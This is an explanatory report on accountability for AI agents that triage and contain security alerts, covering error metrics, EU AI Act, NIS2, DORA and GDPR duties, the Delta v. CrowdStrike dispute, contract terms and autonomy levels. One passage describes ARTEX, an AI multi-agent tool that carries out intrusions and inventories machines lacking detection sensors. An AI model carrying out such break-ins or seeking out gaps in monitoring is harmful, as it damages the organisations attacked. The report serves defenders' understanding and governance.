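# Accountability for AI decisions in security operations: validation, drift monitoring and automated incident response

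## How security tools decide and act

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts review alerts, which are automatic notices that something may be wrong, and decide whether each one signals an attack under way and what to do about it. Software has helped with this for years, and some AI tools now both assess alerts and respond to them. They can cut a computer off from the network, disable an account or block traffic, sometimes before anyone has looked at the alert. This can stop a break-in early, but a mistaken response can lock staff out of a system they need. An organisation that lets software act alone therefore needs evidence that the software is right often enough, and a specific person who can produce that evidence.

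Most security operations tools fall into three categories. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers records from across the organisation and searches them for suspicious combinations. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual laptops and servers, records what programs do there, and can stop a program or isolate the whole machine from the network. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software sends instructions to many other tools by following a playbook, a predefined sequence of response steps. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that chooses its own investigative or response steps and carries them out through tools like these. Containment is any action that limits an attack, such as isolating a device or disabling an account.

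### One alert, from first record to recovery

*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) proposes a design for such an agent and runs one case through it. An attacker tricks a finance analyst into giving up a password and logs in to the analyst's workstation. Within minutes, several alerts appear for odd use of a Windows scripting tool, irregular requests to Kerberos (the service that checks identities on many company networks), possible copying of stored passwords, and a move towards a database server that the analyst has never used.

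Security tools depend on telemetry, the records that machines produce about logins, running programs and connections. No tool can judge activity that no sensor recorded, and attackers exploit that. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a bulletin on an AI attack tool, lists among the observed steps an inventory of which Windows machines lack a particular EDR sensor. A fixed rule reads only the fields its author named. A trained classifier, a model that has learned from past examples to tell hostile activity from harmless activity, needs the same kinds of input it had in training. A SOAR playbook reads data only after something triggers it. An agent can query further records, which is its main advantage at this stage.

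Detection turns records into alerts. A rule fires when a written condition holds, such as a finance account requesting access to a server outside its usual tier, and anyone can read the condition afterwards. A classifier scores each event and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold, but the reason for the score is harder to state because it is spread over many inputs. Playbooks and agents usually start work after an alert is raised. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports that large SIEM installations take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Running a language model over every event would be slow and expensive.

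The next step is triage, which sorts alerts by how much attention they deserve. A rule sorts by a fixed severity label. A classifier can rank alerts or suppress those that resemble past false alarms. A playbook looks up whatever its author listed, such as the user's role. Roy and Singh's agent merges related alerts and adds context: the user has second-tier privileges in finance, the server rates 9 out of 10 for importance, and the user has never accessed it before. Triage changes nothing on the network, but a tool that suppresses an alert has made a decision, and if the alert was real, the mistake may never be discovered.

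The verdict is the judgement of whether the activity is an attack. A rule's verdict is whether it matches, and a classifier's is whether its score is above the threshold. A playbook takes its verdict from another tool or pauses for an analyst to decide. In Roy and Singh's test, a language model proposed three explanations with confidence scores: misuse of a stolen login to move through the network (0.74), abuse of Kerberos tickets to gain privileges (0.52), and a harmless misconfiguration (0.21). The scores add up to 1.47, so they cannot be the probabilities of competing explanations. A second program then compared each explanation with a map of the network and its permissions. It kept the first, kept the second conditionally, and rejected the harmless one because it found no service or scheduled task belonging to that user. That rejection depends on the organisation's records being complete,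 since a legitimate job that nobody recorded would fail the same check.

Choosing a response separates the four kinds of tool most sharply. A rule has one action wired to it. A classifier has none until somebody attaches an action to a score, and a playbook carries out the steps its author picked in advance, whatever is unusual about the case. Roy and Singh's agent ranks its options with a formula:

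score = 0.7 × containment value − 0.3 × business impact

Isolating the workstation, with a containment value of 0.92 and an impact of 0.15, scores 0.599. Disabling the analyst's account (0.84 and 0.30) scores 0.498. Isolation is better on both measures, so the weights don't affect the order here, but in other cases they would. Under the same weights, an action with a containment value of 0.92 and an impact of 1.0 would still score 0.344, so a very disruptive action can get a positive score if it contains the attack well enough. To deal with this, Roy and Singh use a separate check that sends plans with a high projected impact to an analyst. Somebody in the organisation has to choose the weights and the cut-off, and that choice affects what the agent will do more than the language model does.

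A security tool's permissions mostly determine how it can act. A rule built into a firewall or an EDR product acts directly, while a classifier passes its result to a product that can act. SOAR software calls other tools in a fixed order. An agent calls the same tools but decides on the calls as it runs, so its account permissions, rather than a script, limit what it can do. Roy and Singh's design starts in a dry-run mode, which logs intended actions without carrying them out. Their prototype completed its reasoning loop in about half a second, on a sample of 5,000 login events and an invented network of 50 machines. The test showed that the design is feasible, but not how often the agent would be right in a working company.

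Recovery means reconnecting the machine, restoring the account, and checking that the attacker has gone. A rule's block stays in place until a timer or a person lifts it, and a classifier plays no part in recovery. A playbook can undo its steps if its author included the reverse steps. An agent can check whether its action worked and recommend reversing it, but if its first assessment of the situation was wrong, the second may well be wrong too.

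### The two costly errors

A tool at any of these stages can be wrong in two ways. It can act on something harmless, which is a false positive, or it can miss an attack, which is a false negative. Three measures describe how often this happens, and people confuse them constantly. Take an invented tool that judges 1,000 alerts, of which 100 come from real attacks:

| | Judged hostile | Judged harmless | Total |
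|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless activity | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that the tool judged hostile (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of its hostile verdicts that were correct (80 of 125, or 64%). Recall is the share of real attacks that it caught (80 of 100, or 80%). A vendor could truthfully advertise a 5% false-positive rate for this tool, but if a SOC let it isolate machines, harmless alerts would trigger 36% of the isolations. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, and they are usually rarer than in the table. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts traced back to true attacks.

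The most important measure depends on what the tool may do. For a tool that isolates machines, precision shows the owner how many wrong isolations to expect. For a tool that closes alerts, recall matters more but is harder to establish. The user of a wrongly isolated laptop will call within the hour, but a missed attack is counted only if somebody later discovers it by another route. Ndichu and colleagues also track the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Accuracy figures leave these alerts out, although an attack among them does the same damage as one the tool misses.

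### Accountability, causation and liability

Suppose a hospital is moving its patient records to a new server overnight. An administrator's account copies several hundred thousand files in an hour, which looks like theft. An AI agent finds no entry for the work in the hospital's change calendar, concludes that someone has stolen the administrator's password, and isolates the old server. The wards cannot access records until morning.

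Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to the outage: the agent's verdict, the migration team's failure to fill in the calendar, and an engineer's decision, months earlier, to let the agent isolate servers as well as laptops. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision to someone entitled to judge it, and to bear consequences. Here it might rest with the head of security operations, who approved automatic isolation and must now explain that approval to the hospital's board, despite having been asleep at the time. Legal liability is exposure to damages, fines or other sanctions. Depending on the law and the contracts, it could fall on the hospital, on a contractor that runs its SOC or on the agent's vendor. It need not match causal responsibility, so the migration team may owe nothing even if it did the most to cause the outage.

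An AI agent can be part of the explanation for what happened, but it cannot be held responsible, because it cannot answer to a board or lose its job. A strategist at Splunk, which sells SIEM software, makes this point in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, arguing that responsibility stays with named leaders, usually the chief information security officer, however independently the system acts. The article contrasts agents with older scripted workflows, whose failures usually had a plain cause, such as a misfired rule, a wrong setting or a missing data source. An agent works from incomplete information and makes judgement calls, so the leader who approves it is delegating judgement and will have more to explain afterwards.

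### Why teams automate anyway

Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs, had the research firm ViB survey 250 IT and security professionals. According to IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026), 74% of their organisations receive more than 50 alerts a day, and an average investigation takes about 75 minutes. At that rate, investigating 50 alerts a day would take 62.5 hours, or full shifts for about eight analysts. The respondents reported leaving 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% said that an uninvestigated alert later became a serious incident.

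Attackers have also become faster. ARTEX, the subject of the FBI's bulletin of 13 November 2026, is an open-source system in which several language-model agents take a goal in plain language and carry out the stages of a break-in with little human help. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing. Criminals were using it by August, and copies kept spreading after the developer withdrew the original in October. The FBI reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (administrator-level control) in under three hours. An analyst working at the pace in Prophet's survey finishes two investigations in that time, so if the decisive alert is third in the queue, the attacker has privileged access before the analyst has finished investigating it.

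Three hours is at the fast end of the range the FBI saw. Early figures about such attacks deserve some caution. The bulletin at first said that one ARTEX campaign, against customers of a cloud backup service, had "enabled access" to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream organisations. The later wording, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), refers only to "attempted sign-ins".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, published its own account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports its main findings. AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September. The attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness, but the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. The tools are also noisy, which makes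 them easy to detect for now, but the FBI found that ARTEX can set off plenty of alerts and still leave defenders little time for a coordinated response.

This is a good argument for letting something act within minutes, but a weaker one for letting that something be an AI agent. The NCSC holds that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, recently warned that autonomous defensive systems were not yet mature enough to rely on. The agency's eight-point plan, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, relies heavily on simple measures such as closing exposed services, limiting how many requests an account may make, and planting honeytokens, which are decoys placed where no legitimate user would go. A fixed rule that isolates any machine touching a honeytoken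 acts as fast as an agent would and should rarely affect an innocent user. The FBI also reports that endpoint protection blocked attempts by ARTEX to move on to the servers that control a network's accounts. The NCSC does expect AI-driven defence to become the best answer in time.

### How many teams let AI act

Surveys from late 2026 give widely different figures for AI adoption, and security companies with products to sell paid for most of them. Strike48, a security startup, polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, and 74% said they had deployed AI agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May (Infosecurity Magazine, *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*). A month earlier, research by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint had put active use of agentic AI in defence at 25%, with another 20% running pilots, 35% considering it and 20% with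 no plans (Palmer, 2026, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*). Two other surveys fall in between: Prophet's found 40% using AI in daily SOC work and 56% evaluating or piloting it, and one by Dropzone AI, another vendor, found that 39% had AI in full production (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*).

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions. A team that uses a language model to summarise alerts can truthfully report using AI in daily work, and a team with one agent on one narrow task can report having deployed agents. Neither answer shows whether software may isolate a server on its own. Dropzone's figure for autonomous investigations, also 39%, does not show this either, because an investigation can end in a recommendation rather than an action.

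In Strike48's survey, 47% of teams said their policy is for people to execute the agents' actions or approve them in advance, 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% allow high or full autonomy. About half of teams therefore let an agent carry out at least some actions without case-by-case approval, though the labels are the respondents' own and "high autonomy" may mean quite different permissions in different companies. Asked what they would need before trusting an agent to act alone, 57% of respondents chose accuracy proven over time in their own environment, 53% a full audit trail, 46% technical limits that the agent cannot exceed, and 40% a reliable way to undo any action.

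Many organisations let AI agents act without a full audit trail. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action their agents take. These figures cover agents across whole organisations, not only in SOCs.

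## Who is answerable under law and contract

European AI law does not generally forbid a company to let a security agent act without human sign-off. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Most SOC tools fall outside that class, although their marketing often implies that Article 14 applies to them. The duties that apply to an automated isolation or lockout come from cybersecurity law, financial regulation and data protection law. Who pays for a mistake depends mostly on the contract.

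### Why the AI Act leaves most security tools out

A stand-alone AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose matches one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed use closest to a SOC tool's is critical infrastructure, which covers AI intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 of the Act separates safety components from components intended solely for cybersecurity. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which build on that distinction, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and is meant to prevent physical harm to people or property. A tool used solely for cybersecurity does not qualify. This exclusion covers tools that act on threats as well as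 those that only monitor, since one of the Commission's examples is an AI honeypot (a decoy system) that identifies and neutralises threats in real time.

The category applies only where a member state has designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same system falls outside the category when an undesignated company uses it.

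The Commission's electricity examples show how small the difference between a high-risk tool and other tools can be. A tool that monitors a grid operator's communication networks for intruders and malware, and alerts security staff, is not high-risk. The draft notes that such a tool runs independently of the systems that physically control the grid. A tool that looks for anomalies in grid-operation data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown is high-risk. But the draft says a tool that detects anomalies in grid-operation data so that a human operator can check them is not. Both of these anomaly-detection tools support a human decision, and the only visible difference is that the high-risk example names critical functions such as shutdown.

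This matters to any utility whose SOC monitors office networks and control equipment with one product. If an agent can cut off a pump controller, it is harder to argue that the agent is used "solely for cybersecurity". Since the Commission wrote its draft, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has also changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition includes a component whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. Read alone, those words could cover an agent that wrongly isolates a pump. Recital 55 supports the opposite reading, and a utility that gives an agent this power would be wise to have its lawyers record why they think the tool falls outside the definition.

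The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It promised a final version by the end of the year, according to compliance vendor Secure Privacy's guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte found no formal timetable (*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*). Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

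The start date for the high-risk rules is firmer. The Digital Omnibus moved it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that lawmakers chose a fixed date rather than one tied to the publication of technical standards. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Security products change often, and a vendor that replaces the language model inside an agent may struggle to argue that the design has stayed the same.

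Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. It does not require a person to approve each action. The European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, so a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding an approval button.

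### When monitoring staff brings a tool back in

Annex III also covers employment, including AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so a security tool can be high-risk even if it has no role in critical infrastructure. Many SOCs use behaviour analytics, software that learns how each employee normally logs in, moves files and uses applications, then scores departures from that pattern. Under the draft guidelines, "behaviour" includes "adherence or potential adherence to workplace rules", and one example given is employee risk profiling, which insider-threat scoring closely resembles.

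The draft makes an exception for systems deployed "purely and exclusively" for medical or safety reasons or to protect property and company assets. A tool that scores unusual downloads so that analysts can look for stolen accounts should qualify. If the personnel department starts using the same scores in appraisals or to choose whom to discipline, the purpose is no longer exclusively protective. The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and scoring a person's behaviour very likely counts as profiling.

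How a vendor describes its product counts as evidence of the product's purpose. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that a generic clause excluding high-risk uses does not help if the product's marketing promotes them. A brochure that offers to detect both data theft and idle staff could therefore make the product high-risk for everybody who sells it. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, which are much heavier than a user's. Written limits on who may see the scores, and for what purpose, are an easy way to avoid this.

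### What directors must approve

For a large organisation in Europe, the more immediate duty comes from NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, which takes effect through national law. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, along with some smaller ones. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee their implementation and take training. National law must allow those bodies to be held liable if the organisation breaches its security duties.

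Article 21 of NIS2 lists what risk-management measures must cover, including incident handling, business continuity, supplier security and procedures for assessing whether the measures work. NIS2 does not single out AI agents, but a policy that lets software isolate servers touches all of these areas. The board need not choose the threshold at which an agent acts, but it must approve the risk management that includes that threshold. If something goes wrong, minutes recording what the directors knew about the agent's powers and error rates will be useful evidence. For organisations classed as essential, NIS2 requires maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Where other enforcement fails, authorities can seek to temporarily ban a chief executive from exercising managerial functions.

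A mistaken response can also trigger a duty to report. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it. The hospital whose agent isolated the old records server during a migration would have to report the incident if the loss of records severely disrupted its services. It would have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The hospital could miss the first deadline if its SOC logged the isolation as a false positive and took no further action.

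Banks, insurers and other financial firms follow DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025 and replaces the corresponding NIS2 duties for them. Article 9 explicitly allows firms to use automated mechanisms to isolate affected systems during a cyberattack, and it requires networks that staff can sever or segment instantly.

Under Article 5 of DORA, the management body bears ultimate responsibility for the firm's technology risk. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its own compliance. A bank that hires a managed service provider, an outside company, to run its SOC can recover money from the provider after a mistake, but the bank must still answer to its supervisor for that mistake.

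### When software alone locks a person out

Disabling an account, unlike isolating a server, can be a decision about a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Whether a lockout meets this test depends mostly on what the person loses and for how long. An accountant who cannot open email for twenty minutes has probably not suffered a significant effect, but a courier who depends on the account for all their work, or a bank customer who cannot pay rent for a week, probably has.

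The closest precedent is an April 2023 Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and applied Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if another company draws strongly on that score when it decides. Having an analyst click "approve" on every lockout an agent recommends is therefore weak protection. The organisation needs to show that reviewers look at the evidence and sometimes refuse.

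Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. Consent is a poor basis at work, because employees can rarely refuse freely. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions the security and reliability of a service as a purpose for which the law may authorise automated decisions, but a recital does not itself authorise them. Many organisations will therefore rely on contractual necessity, arguing that nobody could offer online accounts safely if stolen ones stayed open until an analyst was free. In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening this test so that a company could rely on the contract even if a human could have made the decision.

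Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must give the person a way to reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. For a SOC, this mostly means practical measures, such as a phone number that locked-out users can call and an analyst with authority to restore the account. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a February 2025 ruling on the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of how the company used the person's data to reach the result. A confidence score with no record of what produced it would not be enough.

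### Why product liability law offers a business little

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects without proof of fault. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update under its control. A court can presume the defect, or the link between defect and damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely.

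The directive compensates only natural persons, so a company that a faulty security agent has shut down for a day cannot claim under it. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. An online shop's lost sales are pure economic loss, which does not trigger liability under the directive.

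A patient injured because doctors could not open the hospital's records might have a claim against the maker of the agent. The patient would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a single wrong verdict from a tool known to be fallible may not prove that. The directive stops the manufacturer from using a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. Whether the hospital can recover its own losses depends on its contract with the vendor and on national law.

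### Disclosure and personal exposure in the United States

American law has no general counterpart to NIS2 Article 20, and much of the pressure on listed companies comes from their duty to tell investors the truth. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted rules requiring listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cyber risk and who oversees that work.

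The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or information. When it adopted the rules, it explained that an accident can qualify even without malicious activity. It is unclear whether the definition covers an agent isolating a healthy machine by mistake, because the company authorised the agent to isolate machines, but presumably not healthy ones. If the outage is big enough to matter to investors, that ambiguity is unlikely to be a safe reason not to disclose it.

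The SEC's suit against SolarWinds is one of two cases that have shaped how security chiefs see their own risk. SolarWinds makes network-management software, and in 2020 it emerged that attackers had hidden malicious code in its updates to reach its customers. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud and failures of internal control. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He rejected the theory that weak cybersecurity breached the rules on internal accounting controls, but let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website that described its security practices. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. Brown was a defendant for two years, and no court found him liable.

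In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and concealing a felony. The commission, the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber when hackers took data on about 57 million riders and drivers in 2016. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for honest researchers and had them sign agreements that falsely described what had happened. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

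Neither case punished a security chief for a bad technical decision. In the claim that survived longest against Brown, the SEC alleged that a public description of security was false. Sullivan's crime was concealment. A chief who approves an agent in good faith is in a very different position, even if the agent then takes down a server. The risk grows if the company has told customers that analysts review every containment action when they review one in ten, or if somebody edits the record after an outage.

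### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The largest pending dispute over a security tool that broke its customer's machines is between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike, which sells the Falcon endpoint protection software. A faulty Falcon update on 19 July 2024 crashed more than eight million Windows computers worldwide. A wrong AI verdict did not cause the crash, but Delta's legal position is much like that of a customer harmed by one, because CrowdStrike's software acted on Delta's machines without case-by-case approval and the losses far exceeded what CrowdStrike had agreed to pay.

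Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for some 1.3 million customers. It says it reset 40,000 servers by hand and lost more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging that the company had sent the update to all customers at once with almost no testing. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of their help. American and United were close to normal within three days, while Delta took five. That difference will matter if the case reaches damages, because a court may refuse to award damages for losses that the claimant could reasonably have avoided.

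On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's request to dismiss the case. At this stage a court takes the claimant's allegations as true and considers whether they could support a claim, without deciding what happened. Georgia's test is especially favorable to claimants. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* gives the fullest account of the order.

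Two main claims survived: gross negligence, an extreme form of carelessness, and computer trespass, based on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike installed the update even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates. Delta had already withdrawn its claims under product liability law and Georgia's consumer protection statute. Accounts of the fraud claims differ. Transportation Today describes them as dismissed outright, but in the passage it quotes from the order, the court rejects fraudulent inducement only for statements made before 30 June 2022, the date of the parties' contract. A narrower fraud claim, about an alleged promise not to install an unauthorised "back door", went forward.

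Gross negligence matters because the contract caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any surviving claims to be worth single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of what Delta wants. Georgia also applies the economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from suing in tort, the law of civil wrongs, over losses from a broken contract. The judge found Delta's general arguments against the rule unpersuasive and observed that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to exclude it. But Georgia courts generally refuse to let a clause limiting liability protect a party from its own gross negligence. Delta may therefore be able to recover more than the cap if it proves that CrowdStrike failed to take even slight care, but probably not if it proves only ordinary carelessness.

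According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, the judge let the claim proceed based on Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error, and on a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". A vendor with records of its tests, even tests that missed the fault, would be much better placed to show that it took some care.

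Delta's case against CrowdStrike was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, and no court had decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. That month a federal judge dismissed a shareholders' suit against the company because the shareholders had not plausibly alleged an intent to defraud, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). The same judge had dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025, holding that the federal law deregulating airlines overrode their claims. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, affirmed that dismissal in a one-word opinion on 20 May. Delta went on using Falcon after the ruling.

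### Moving the risk by contract

Most customers will never litigate on Delta's scale, so the terms they sign will largely determine what they can recover. Suppose a company pays a vendor €300,000 a year for an AI agent and pays a managed service provider €600,000 a year to run it. The agent wrongly isolates the order system, and the company spends €1.2 million on recovery and loses €3.8 million in revenue, for a total loss of €5 million. Assume the vendor and the provider are both in breach.

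| Contract terms | Vendor pays | Provider pays | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cap is one year's fees; lost revenue excluded | €0.3m | €0.6m | €4.1m |
| As above, but the provider disclaims actions the customer approved in advance | €0.3m | €0 | €4.7m |
| Vendor's cap is five years' fees; provider's cap is one year's; lost revenue counts as direct loss | €1.5m | €0.6m | €2.9m |

The invented customer bears more than half the loss even on the best of these terms. Raising the cap helps only if the contract also covers the relevant losses, because a €10 million cap is worth little if another clause excludes lost revenue. Customers can ask for a list of losses that count as direct, such as overtime, hardware, outside specialists and revenue lost during the outage. A vendor will reasonably resist unlimited liability, since one bad update can hit all of its customers on the same day.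 A higher cap that applies only to wrongful automated actions is easier to negotiate.

Liability caps usually have exceptions for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct, set by either the contract or the governing law. The governing law therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. German law, for instance, does not let a company use its standard terms to exclude liability for its own gross negligence, while English law mostly tests standard terms between businesses for reasonableness. The exception is more useful if the contract defines gross negligence, for example by stating that it includes sending an untested change to every customer at once.

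Contract terms that give the customer control over changes matter as much as terms about money. Delta's trespass claim rests on its refusal of automatic updates, so a customer that refuses them should get the refusal in writing and check that it covers every kind of update, including new detection content and new AI models. The contract can also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model behind an agent. Without that notice, the customer may be relying on tests of an earlier version of the system.

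Managed service providers create another gap in accountability. They often resell a vendor's tool, and their terms may treat containment as something they do on the customer's instructions. After a mistaken isolation, the provider can blame the tool, and the vendor can reply that it has no contract with the customer. The customer can close this gap by making the provider as responsible for its suppliers' tools as for its own. The customer should also sign a list of the actions the provider may take without asking, because a vague approval of "containment" lets the provider claim that the customer agreed to everything. In return, the provider can fairly refuse responsibility for outages that result from the customer's failure to mention a migration.

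Regulatory roles are harder to transfer by contract. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) analyses the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's transparency duties. Under those guidelines, the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. If the same reading holds for high-risk systems, a company that decides its provider should use a given agent, and sets the agent's limits, could be the deployer even though it does not operate the agent itself. For financial firms, DORA also prescribes some of the contract terms. Article 30 requires terms on service levels, help during incidents and termination. For services that support critical or important functions, it also requires rights of access, inspection and audit.

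Every such contract, regulated or not, should give the customer a right to evidence. Without the agent's logs, the version of the model that acted and the vendor's test records, a customer will struggle to show negligence, let alone gross negligence. The contract should set how long the vendor must keep this evidence and how quickly it must hand it over, since a vendor facing a claim has little reason to hurry.

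Insurance can cover some of the losses that contracts leave with the customer, though not automatically. United Airlines' cyber insurer has told a federal court that it owes nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. An insurer that does pay may then sue the vendor to recover the money. Gross (2026), in *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*, reports that Delaware's Supreme Court revived two such suits in February 2026, which insurers had brought against the software company Blackbaud after a ransomware attack. The insurer generally inherits the customer's rights along with their limits, so a low liability cap applies to it too. Some vendors ask customers to waive the insurer's right to sue. A customer should check its policy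 before agreeing, because it can lose its cover if the policy does not allow the waiver.

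## Deciding what the system may do alone and who owns it

Before a customer can sign a list of actions that a provider may take without asking, someone has to decide which actions belong on it. Many organisations have never formally done so. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work under strict policy, while 39% said their use was informal and had no policy. A team without a policy has to work out what its AI may do from tool settings, written procedures and the memory of whoever installed it. Lenny Zeltser, who created the malware-analysis toolkit REMnux, published the matrix in August 2026 to give security leaders one table for recording these decisions.

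### One kind of action at a time

An agent that removes phishing mail has to read and delete messages. A mistaken read changes nothing, though it may expose private mail, while a mistaken deletion can permanently destroy a contract. Zeltser sets a level of autonomy for each kind of action, because a single grant to the agent would cover both. His summary for the training company SANS lists five kinds: read, write, send, spend and delete. These suit an office assistant better than a SOC tool. Isolating one laptop and revoking every password in a company would both count as writes, so a security team needs finer categories.

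Zeltser also separates authority, which is what an agent may do, from autonomy, which is how independently it may do it. An agent can have authority to delete mail and still need a person's approval for each deletion. His scale of autonomy has five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | All the work |
| Advisory | Recommends an action | Carries it out |
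| Supervised | Carries out the action once approved | Approves each action before it takes effect |
| Conditional | Acts within set limits | Handles exceptions |
| Independent | Acts on its own | Audits the actions afterwards |

He adapted the scale from the one that SAE, an engineering standards body, uses for self-driving cars. The biggest step is from Supervised to Conditional, because at Conditional and above the AI can act without anyone approving each action. *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), a conference talk with its own five-level scale, criticizes vendors for calling products autonomous when a person must still take part in every action. It also argues that the customer grants autonomy, based on evidence gathered over time, so a vendor cannot build it in.

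For any one kind of action, the decision can follow these steps:

1. Describe the action narrowly enough that two people would agree on what falls under it. "Isolate a staff laptop" passes this test and "contain threats" does not.
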